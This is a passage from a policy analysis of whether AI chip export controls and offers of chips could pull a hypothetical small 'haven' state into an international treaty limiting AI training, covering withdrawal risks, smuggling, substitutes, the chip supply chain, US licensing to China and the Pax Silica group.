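Negotiators may also ask for the wrong things. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes researchers who would ask only for AI safety and security measures, such as reporting accidents, protecting model weights and checking who rents large amounts of computing. Other officials might want military bases, votes at the United Nations or a break with the Chinese company Huawei. A buyer will accept only so many conditions, so each unrelated demand leaves less room to ask for treaty membership. Even friendly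 buyers have limits. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have made allies invest in American data centres before buying large quantities of chips (Reuters, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, 2026).

A Carnegie paper questioned whether Washington had enough officials to negotiate dozens of separate deals, since one agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had taken months. It also warned that American negotiators could misjudge how badly other countries want chips. Asking for too little would give away an important technology for minor concessions, while asking for too much might push the buyer to China. Common terms for all members would reduce the number of negotiations, but the coalition would still have to guess what a small rich state would accept.

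### Joining, stocking up and leaving

The main danger in trading chips for membership is that a country could leave the treaty and keep the chips. Suppose the country in the example signs the treaty, buys 100,000 accelerators and uses them lawfully for a year. It then expels the inspectors and lets the firm begin its run, becoming a haven that the coalition itself equipped. O'Keefe warns that a state might defect and "still walk away with shared assets", including model weights as well as chips.

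A government that thinks only of its own advantage will stay in the treaty as long as this holds:

value of future deliveries and services > gain from breaking the rules with the chips it already has

Each delivery increases what the state could gain by leaving the treaty, so the temptation to leave is strongest just after a large shipment, when the state has many chips and may wait years for the next order. The firm could increase the temptation by paying the government more for the forbidden run than the next shipment is worth.

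The stricter rules for chip-making equipment in the MIRI drafts would keep a member dependent on its suppliers for longer, but they would not stop it from completing a training run with chips it has already imported.

Suppliers could deliver the chips in stages, so that a state would lose future deliveries if it left the treaty. If they sent the 100,000 chips in five yearly batches, a state that left after the first would have 20,000. The run in the example would then take it 450 days instead of 90, which gives other members almost a year longer to respond.

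How much this helps depends on the treaty's limits. At 40% of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in ninety days. A country with fewer chips would need longer to reach the level at which Belfield wants scrutiny, and could still do a lot of useful work. To keep a ninety-day run below the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations, it could have only about 320. Offering chips therefore suits a treaty that supervises very large runs much better than one that halts AI development, because under a halt any shipment large enough to attract a government would also provide enough computing power to break the rules.

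The diffusion rule also had limits that rose each year, but they were meant to keep middle-group countries at least a year behind the leaders. It would have allowed approved companies from those countries 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. A treaty with a fixed limit would need to base its batches of chips on that limit, however far ahead the leaders were.

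The coalition could also keep the chips and rent out their computing power. A member would use a data centre in a supplier country, which could cut off access at once if the member broke the rules. If the suppliers instead installed their own chips in the member's territory, the member's government could seize them. Winter-Levy describes similar fears about American data centres in the Gulf. Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 is one precedent.

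Many governments would value rented computing less than chips of their own. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing number of countries that want control over how people build and use AI inside their borders. Some governments may care more about what AI can do for them than about owning the chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their desire for advanced computing of their own. A working AI system for hospitals may satisfy a health minister, but it would not satisfy a government that fears depending on the United States.

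Special hardware might let a state own chips without being free to misuse them. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed permission from another party. If the country in the example left the treaty, the coalition would stop sending permissions. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such devices would resist a rich opponent, and a government that holds the chips can take as long as it likes to attack them. *Article V*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that engineers could refit existing chips for secure monitoring in one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. That is an optimistic guess, and nobody has tested the technology against a determined state.

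The treaty could also require a state to give up its chips when it leaves, as the MIRI drafts do. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would have a departing member spend its twelve months' notice helping inspectors make sure it could no longer train or run dangerous models. A state that leaves over a dispute about trade or fees might comply, but one that leaves to do forbidden training has no reason to, and it could fit four 90-day training runs into the notice period.

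No one has tried these remedies together on a state that wanted to become an AI haven. Renting looks the most useful against the country in the example, because it lets the country keep the least when it quits. It is also the offer most likely to disappoint a government that wants its own chips. Suppliers might have more success by letting a member own enough chips for everyday use and renting it the rest.

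### Why the offer should come early

Supporters of this trade want suppliers to make the offer while buyers have few alternatives. Winter-Levy describes the argument for bargaining now, before growing Chinese chip production erodes American leverage. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy write in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure. The Stanford FSI memo describes the American opportunity to shape the spread of AI as narrow and probably shrinking. All three concern American or democratic influence, but a treaty coalition without China would face the same competitor. O'Keefe thinks China would seriously weaken Chips for Peace if it built an independent chip industry and stayed out.

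Timing matters for a small haven even if no rival supplier appears. Once the haven has bought 100,000 chips on the open market, the coalition can offer only newer or additional chips, and it would have to persuade the government to open up a data center that is already running. The coalition would have to offer more than it would have earlier, and the firm might finish its work during the negotiations.

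Belfield thinks governments can strengthen their export controls now and decide later whether to turn them into a treaty, since the controls keep that option open. This makes sense for countries the controls already cover, but it is riskier for a country that can still buy chips freely, because each shipment it receives in the meantime leaves the coalition with less to offer later.

Suppliers can offer chips early without delivering them early. They could promise a new member ten years of chips and send only what it could lawfully use each year, so that it would still stand to lose most of them if it left.

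## The case that withholding chips is a weak and self-defeating lever

Neither a promise of ten years of chips nor a threat to withhold them all will sway a government that can get chips elsewhere or manage with few. Sceptics expect more governments to be in that position over time. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) calls it outdated to treat chips as a "permanent chokepoint" for AI. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, warns that a supplier may lose its leverage sooner if it adds conditions to its sales.

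Sceptics often treat four separate arguments as one, though any of them could be true without the others. They say that smugglers and middlemen get round export controls, that buyers who can't get the best chips make or find others, that developers improve AI by means other than adding chips, and that states fearing a cutoff avoid depending on the supplier.

Nearly all the evidence concerns China, which has a chip industry, a huge pool of engineers and enough weight in world trade to retaliate. China also wants chips every year for a whole economy. The haven in the example has no chip industry and wants 100,000 chips once. It would be much worse than China at replacing what suppliers withhold, but far fewer chips would have to get past the controls to meet its needs.

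### Controls leak

Chatham House argues that soaring demand has made chip controls hard to enforce, and compares them with controls on spyware, where brokers and resellers reportedly helped the trade grow despite bans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more basic reason. Export controls work only if governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips, but the controls themselves don't give governments any of these abilities.

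Governments also tend to discover chip smuggling late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes several American cases in which investigators traced the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, including one with an arrest in October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutions that come this late may deter other smugglers, but they would not interrupt a ninety-day training run.

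Earlier controls had similar trouble. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that CoCom's members granted each other thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, and that about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology by the early 1980s. The Japanese firm Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviets used Toshiba's machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

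A small haven has no intelligence service like the KGB, and it would find large purchases harder to hide than China does. China imports so much electronic equipment that a few racks of servers attract little notice, whereas a country with no data-centre industry would have to explain 1,400 racks. But the haven needs relatively little computing power. Chinese firms already rent about twelve times as much abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate. A smuggling route that made little difference to China could therefore supply the haven's whole project.

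### Denied buyers find substitutes

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Soviet agents obtained plenty of Western technology, but Soviet factories struggled to use it. Managers had quotas to meet and no reason to risk new methods, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, it was out of date. Chinese firms are much better at learning from what they obtain. When the United States blocked Nvidia's best chips, Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion worth of weaker versions that were still legal, and linked many of them together. They are also training more of their models on Chinese chips.

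Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) suggests that a complete cutoff could push rivals to develop their own chips sooner, while limited sales of less powerful chips could keep them behind for longer. If so, withholding chips now would leave suppliers with less leverage later.

Recent events only partly support this argument. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip just below the company's best. In a memo, Tang and Tran found no sign that this had weakened Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing reportedly allowed some imports only if the buyers also bought Chinese chips. If China will build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips, refusing to sell them gives up less future leverage than sceptics claim. But the memo appeared only weeks after the change, and Beijing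 may already have committed to self-sufficiency because of years of earlier controls.

None of this would help a country of five million build a chip industry, but such a country could copy the use of weaker chips. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of the weaker H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. At that rate the haven would need at least 300,000 chips, and roughly 400 megawatts instead of 130 if each drew as much power as an H100. It would also have to buy them before suppliers extended the ban. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the United States widened its definition of restricted chips in October 2023.

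The haven could also hope for a rival supplier, but that depends on decisions in another country. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%. China is the obvious candidate to break that monopoly. Under the MIRI plan, China would help lead the coalition, so its growing chip industry would strengthen the ban. If China stayed outside, the same industry could equip the haven. Evidence that China can replace American chips is therefore of little use in judging a small state's leverage unless we know which side China is on and whether it has chips to spare.

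### Progress comes from more than chips

Developers can get more out of the chips they have by using more efficient algorithms and running finished models with less computing power. Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals. Chatham House accepts that export controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that they did not prevent this model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. A company that needs two thousand chips still depends on a supplier, but it is much harder to stop than one that needs a hundred thousand.

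Better methods may reduce the computing power a model needs much faster than the threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cite. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates as high as 60-fold. If a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips running for ninety days, then at the threefold rate the same model would take about 33,000 chips after one year and 11,000 after two. At the 60-fold rate, it would take about 1,700 after one year and 28 after two. The coalition might keep 11,000 chips out of a small country, but it has little hope of keeping out 28.

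Defenders reply that better methods help everyone. The paper on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees argues that the same advances usually make the largest training runs more efficient too, so whoever has the most chips can stay ahead. That is a good answer in a race, and it may be enough for a treaty like Belfield's, whose members go on building advanced models under supervision. It doesn't work for a treaty that halts training, because members who have stopped gain nothing from better methods, and a model dangerous enough to justify the halt is just as dangerous if it takes less compute to train.

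Of the four arguments, this one applies most directly to a small haven, which can read published research and hire people who know how to use it. But the haven would be relying on other people's progress. If treaty members restricted research, it would have to make most of its own advances with whatever staff it could attract. DeepSeek, by contrast, could draw on the graduates of a very large country. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments might well notice if top researchers moved to the haven.

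Chatham House also argues that countries gain from AI by spreading it through their economies, and that smaller models often work well for this. This is a fair criticism of a policy meant to win an economic race, but it has little bearing on a haven whose client wants one very capable model.

### States avoid a supplier that can cut them off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) contains the best-known statement of the idea that a supplier weakens itself by using its power. The paper explains how economic networks give some states power over others. Businesses prefer the network that most others already use, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

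A government can use a hub as leverage only if it has laws and agencies that can give orders to the firms that run it. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to act together. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based service that carried payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. The United States and its European allies could use it to exclude other countries as long as they agreed. Nobody can do the same with oil, because too many countries sell it.

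Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in such a network until staying does them more harm than leaving would. Each time a powerful state uses a hub against somebody, other states have more reason to think they may be next. They may leave the network, build another, or look for hubs of their own to use in return. Farrell and Newman note that an American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, seems to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips. They expect rivals to wear the system down slowly. Change would come faster if allies left, because allies control some of the hubs or could build their own.

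The theory is hard to test because it gives no timetable and does not specify how much use is too much. Almost any government funding for a local data centre could count as confirmation. But the United States has given other countries reasons to worry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces American controls from chips to the weights of advanced models. A later letter required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.

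Conditions on sales can have the same effect as refusals. Tang and Tran point out that strict checks on customers raise fears of spying and give governments a reason to own computing power that foreigners don't supervise. The Fudan University article objects to the draft rule that Washington withdrew in March 2026, which could have let US officials inspect data centres abroad and read their operating logs. It argues that such demands force countries to choose between advanced chips and control of their own digital infrastructure.

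An AI treaty would need inspections at least as intrusive as these, though they might cause less resentment if they also covered American data centres. CoCom's members put up with limits on military technology but objected when Washington used the controls in other quarrels with Moscow, such as one over the trial of a Soviet dissident. A coalition that cut off chips only for breaches of the treaty would give other states less reason to fear it.

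In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman write that adversaries and even allies were likely to "disconnect, hide, or retaliate". China can do all three. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, the minerals used in high-performance magnets, and threatened to shut down American car factories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States then rolled back tariffs and narrowed some proposed export restrictions.

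A small haven has no such minerals to withhold and needs foreign chip makers to train anything, but it can hide its purchases. The 2025 essay predicts that smaller powers will turn to less accountable and less transparent channels of trade. A would-be haven could use front companies and foreign middlemen, and buy large quantities before anyone signs a treaty. Barnett warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips. Repeated threats might therefore push a small state to buy early and in secret, while doing little to make it self-sufficient.

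Chatham House advises middle powers to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states because American policy is so unpredictable. If countries essential to the chip supply chain followed this advice, the coalition could lose control of chips even if the haven did nothing to cause it.

### What a leaky control can still do

Chip controls can be useful without stopping every illegal shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concedes that a smuggler could evade any one of its proposed checks, but argues that each adds cost and trouble and that these compound. If three independent checks each stopped 30% of illegal shipments, about a third would get through. The haven would then have to buy roughly 290,000 chips to receive 100,000, raising its bill from $3 billion to almost $9 billion. A large sovereign fund might pay that, but losing two of every three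 chips would make the project very hard to keep secret.

Delay may matter more than cost. A former head of the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cautions that the Soviet economy's own failings may explain more of the gap. Delay helps a treaty only if members use the time to find the holdout's project, offer its government a deal or stop the work. Tang and Tran complain that the US government has never decided whether to cap Chinese AI, slow it or shape its development. The MIRI plan needs a cap, because a haven that completes its project three years late still defeats the halt.

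Chatham House itself wants to keep export controls, but as one layer among several. It suggests adding compute thresholds, checks on who rents cloud computing power, and limits on what people may ask advanced models to do. These would hinder a haven that rents computing power from members, but they would do much less about a haven with its own chips, where no member can enforce a threshold or turn off a model.

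### What would change each side's mind

Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, lists many of the same dangers as the sceptics. He thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to cooperate, but that restraint could become impossible if such states hold enough untracked chips. The two sides disagree mostly about how far these trends have gone and how fast they will continue.

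The public record is probably biased somewhat towards the sceptics, because the news covers seizures of smuggled chips but usually not projects abandoned for lack of chips. Better evidence would come from cases that resemble a small haven outside the treaty.

| Fact in dispute | What should make defenders doubt the lever | What should make sceptics trust it more |
|---|---|---|
| Whether supplier states act together | One supplier keeps selling to a buyer that the others refuse | Suppliers refuse the same buyer for years, at a cost to their own firms |
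| Whether other equipment offers further points of control | A buyer easily replaces memory, networking or power equipment that suppliers withhold | Projects with enough processors stall for lack of other parts |
| How many chips smugglers can deliver | Investigators find tens of thousands of smuggled chips in one small country | Thorough audits of small countries keep finding only small lots |
| How useful old chips remain | An operator completes a very large run on old chips without the maker's support | Old clusters fail quickly once spare parts run out |
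| Whether members can police rented computing | A customer completes a forbidden run by splitting it among several providers | Providers reliably catch test customers who try this |
| How small states respond to pressure | They stockpile chips or hide their purchases | They accept inspections to keep their supply |
| Whether a rival supplier appears | A maker outside the coalition exports large numbers of good chips | Makers outside the coalition can't meet demand at home |
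| How many chips a dangerous model needs | Small teams soon match leading models with a few hundred chips | Matching leading models continues to take many thousands of chips |

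## Who makes AI accelerators, and whether the supplier states would act together

Following Nvidia's H200 from design to delivery is a convenient way to identify the supplier states. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and American officials have spent much of the past year arguing about whether to allow its sale to China.

### How an H200 gets made

Engineers at Nvidia, in California, design the processor with software that lays out its 80 billion transistors and checks for errors before manufacture. Three companies accounted for about three quarters of world sales of this software in 2024. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA belongs to a German group but does much of its work in the United States.

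Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market, according to Fishman. Its main rivals (AMD, Google and Amazon) are also American. Outside the United States, a few small firms in South Korea, Japan and Britain design AI chips, and Chinese firms offer a much wider choice.

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no chip factory, so TSMC in Taiwan prints the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in 2025 and makes nearly all the leading accelerators. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel have manufacturing processes close to TSMC's.

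The H200's processor is unusually large, so a wafer yields perhaps fifty or sixty usable ones. The haven's 100,000 chips would take about 2,000 wafers, and TSMC processes millions a year. An order that small would not stand out, so TSMC would have to know who the real customer was to catch it.

TSMC depends on suppliers of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. These machines contain German mirrors and lasers, and a light source developed by an American subsidiary. The tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography.

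TSMC then packages the processor beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory from South Korean and American makers. Finally, a server maker puts eight H200s into a machine with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, some of them in Mexico, South-east Asia and the United States. Server making is the least concentrated step, and it is often the first at which a seller has a delivery address for the chip.

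| Step | Main firms | Concentration | When a refusal would affect a haven with no chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (Germany and US) | Three firms had about three quarters of sales in 2024 | After years, and only if it designs its own chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia has more than 85% | At the next order |
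| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | One maker of EUV machines | After years, by limiting new factories elsewhere |
| Other chip-making tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | A few makers of each tool | After years, in the same way |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | TSMC had about 70% of contract revenue in 2025 | Within months, as finished stock runs out |
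| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads in accelerators | Within months |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Many makers | At the next order, though the buyer can try another maker |

### The foreign direct product rule

Many of these firms are not American, but the United States claims authority over much of what they make. Under its foreign direct product rule, a seller can need an American export licence for goods made abroad, even if they never pass through the United States. The rule can cover goods made with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology.

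The rule covers a foreign product made with American tools only if the production method, the kind of product, and the destination or buyer all fall within limits that the US Commerce Department has set. In 2020 the department used the rule to stop foreign factories, including TSMC's, from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It added versions for advanced AI chips and supercomputers in October 2022, and one for chip-making equipment in December 2024. The equipment version exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with controls of their own. An ally that restricts its own exporters can therefore keep American officials out of its licensing decisions.

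TSMC uses American tools throughout its factories, so if the Commerce Department extended the rule to the haven, TSMC could not lawfully send it a covered chip, whatever Taiwan's government thought. The department can act fast. It issued its November 2026 rule on South-east Asia and Brazil, which covered five countries at once, as an interim final rule, which can take effect before public comment.

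Foreign firms obey American export rules because the United States can fine them or cut them off from American tools, software and customers. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million after the Commerce Department said it had sold Huawei drives covered by the foreign direct product rule. Seagate's two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed. A chip factory has more to lose than a disk-drive maker because it needs spare parts and engineers from its American toolmakers to keep running.

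But a factory can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for its Ascend 910B accelerator from TSMC, according to Bangkok Post's *Huawei seeks AI chip customers in Middle East, Thailand*. Another Chinese company had reportedly placed the order. Each die is much weaker than an H100, but Huawei obtained 29 times as many dies as the number of chips the haven wants. A haven could try the same method, although it would have to find a plausible chip designer to place the order for it.

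### Which states have to refuse

Every step in making a chip must succeed, so one steadfast refusal can close a whole route. The coalition therefore needs at least one member on each route to accelerators that is able and willing to refuse before the haven has its chips.

Some well-known chokepoints are therefore less useful against a small haven than they look. If ASML stopped selling lithography machines, TSMC could still make H200s with the ones it already has. The haven needs finished accelerators rather than a factory, so the states that matter most at first are those that can stop accelerators from reaching it.

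| Route to accelerators | Who could close it quickly | What might keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| American designs | The United States | Washington grants licences, or the buyer hides its identity |
| Other foreign designs made in Taiwan or South Korea | The United States through its rule, or the government where the factory stands | The factory does not know its real customer |
| Chinese designs made in China | China | Beijing stays outside the coalition |
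| Resale by owners in other countries | The owner's government or the host's | Neither keeps track of the chips |

The United States and China are probably the smallest coalition that could stop the haven from buying newly made accelerators this year. Taiwan and South Korea would make enforcement much easier, since they can inspect factories and question exporters on their own territory. They would also be a safeguard if the United States wavered, although neither could easily overrule an American decision to sell.

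The Netherlands and Japan matter over a longer period, mostly because of China. Their restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many accelerators Chinese factories can make, and so how many China could spare for other countries. A coalition without China would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation more than a coalition that included China.

O'Keefe puts the American and allied share of the supply chain's value at more than 90%. That figure can be misleading here, because the haven needs so few chips. A producer outside that group with a few per cent of world production could supply all the chips the haven needs, if its chips were good enough and it chose to sell.

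### American sales to China

Losing the United States would weaken the coalition most, and recent American policy has changed direction several times. In May 2025 the American government required licences for sales of chip-design software to China, then dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade truce. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

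The Commerce Department put this into effect the next month. Its Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, provided that exporters meet certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the text in the Federal Register (2026). Total processing performance is roughly a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

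Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US approved more than 879,000. These figures come from licence records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent was cleared to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the car maker BYD 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. These four companies account for about 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

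An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and the MI325X is faster. The approvals therefore covered at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, almost nine times as many as the haven wants. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) describes several approvals for 75,000 chips each, and two of these would be more than enough to equip the haven.

China received far fewer chips than the licences allowed. Mathur notes that the orders he describes were still listed in the records as "not shipped". None of the H200s had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. Beijing's reluctance to let companies import American chips may explain some of the gap. The licences are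 still good evidence of what Washington was prepared to allow.

The US government also had money at stake, because the plan gave it a 25% fee. At $30,000 a chip, the price assumed for the haven, the approved chips would be worth about $26 billion and the fee about $6.6 billion. Refusing the haven would give up far less in sales, since its whole order would be worth $3 billion, against about $100 billion for all the chips companies asked to sell to China. The haven also could not retaliate by withholding rare earths.

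But suppliers can have other reasons to sell to a small rich state. Bangkok Post reports that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia struck deals in 2025 for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, more than ten times the haven's order. Neither these sales nor the Chinese licences broke a treaty. American officials would be under more pressure to refuse such sales if they had promised other governments they would and believed the buyer was building something dangerous. But companies and friendly governments would also ask them for exceptions.

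### The quarrel over Megaspeed

In November 2026 the Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed publicly over Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore that reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. If it spent all of that on accelerators at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 130,000, more than the haven needs. Chinese firms had used Nvidia chips through Megaspeed, and some people accused it of sending chips into China illegally. Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of this.

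Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on an export-control list for months. The decision belonged to the Commerce Department, which "has the pen", he said in an interview quoted by The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The same article cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on chip sales to China. Bessent also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, which appears to conflict with Trump's decision to allow the H200.

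Two days later the Commerce Department released its new rule on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments do not usually name someone else as the author when they announce their own rules. The reported quarrel was about Megaspeed, not the wording of the rule, but the announcement suggests that Commerce did not want to be credited with the rule, or perhaps blamed for it.

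The slow investigation is more worrying for a treaty than the rivalry. Commerce officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. The investigation was still open in November 2026. A haven could buy its chips and finish several ninety-day training runs in that time. A country that openly refused to sign would be an easier case than a company that denies breaking the law, but the country might well buy through such companies.

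Congress has pushed for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The amended bill included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China. Members of both parties evidently want to restrict sales to a rival, but they might feel less strongly about a friendly country that had stayed outside a treaty, especially if they disliked the treaty themselves.

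### What allies have done

The allies have kept to one costly restriction for years, which should carry weight with sceptics. Since 2019 the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to send an EUV machine to China, although China is one of ASML's largest markets.

The allies were slower to agree on older equipment. The United States introduced broad controls on chip-making tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, writes that the Americans had to persuade Japan after its equipment exports to China surged. Some Japanese officials and business leaders feared that Beijing would retaliate and that firms with many Chinese customers would suffer. ASML kept selling China large numbers of its less advanced machines, and China accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024. SMIC, the main Chinese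 contract chip maker, produces Huawei's accelerators without EUV.

Park thinks the controls cost some allies more than others, and that Washington has to acknowledge this and make up for it if it wants the controls to last. He also says that reports of disagreement among American officials about selling Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, weakened confidence in the controls. A Japanese toolmaker can reasonably ask why it should give up Chinese orders while Nvidia seeks permission to sell chips to China.

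Refusing chips to a country of five million would cost the allies very little, because it has no chip factories and so ASML and Tokyo Electron have no sales there to lose. The larger cost would come from restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which a coalition would have to keep doing for as long as China stayed outside the treaty. The Netherlands and Japan would be giving up sales to a very large customer, partly to keep chips from the smaller country.

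Taiwan has also acted on its own authority. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese exporters need government permission to supply them. Taiwan can therefore use its own law to stop TSMC from supplying a customer, which would matter if the United States became less reliable.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to an existing supplier coalition. The State Department announced it in December 2025, and its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, commits members to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the group as an attempt to bring together countries with different strengths. Japan and South Korea make chips and equipment, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the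 United Arab Emirates bring energy and a lot of money.

The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, were partners in Pax Silica in April 2026 but had not signed its declaration. The EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The member list in Combs (2026), *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan. The group had 24 members by then.

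Only ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor". It provides for working groups and reaffirms cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each country keeps its own export policy. The declaration does not commit signatories to refuse a buyer because another signatory has done so.

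Singapore's position shows how little the declaration settles. Within about a day of its signing, the United States announced that high-performance chips bound for Singapore would need a licence. It was treating Singapore both as a partner in protecting the supply chain and as a place from which chips might be diverted. Singapore may be both, but a supplier coalition would need some way to decide which members to trust with large stocks of chips.

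Pax Silica's purpose also differs greatly from that of an AI treaty. In an interview for IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the group, said that "there's no ceiling to technology" and that his government saw AI more as an economic opportunity than as something to constrain. Members joined a group that promised investment and help with buying American AI, and some might leave if it began to restrict AI development.

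Pax Silica could still be useful to a treaty coalition. Its officials know each other, and its working groups cover supply-chain cooperation and security. Governments could use these contacts to share the names of suspicious buyers. Rich states with no leading chip industry, such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, already belong to it and have reasons to stay. But a government that wanted the group to deny chips to a haven would have to negotiate that duty from the beginning.

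### Whether China would equip a haven

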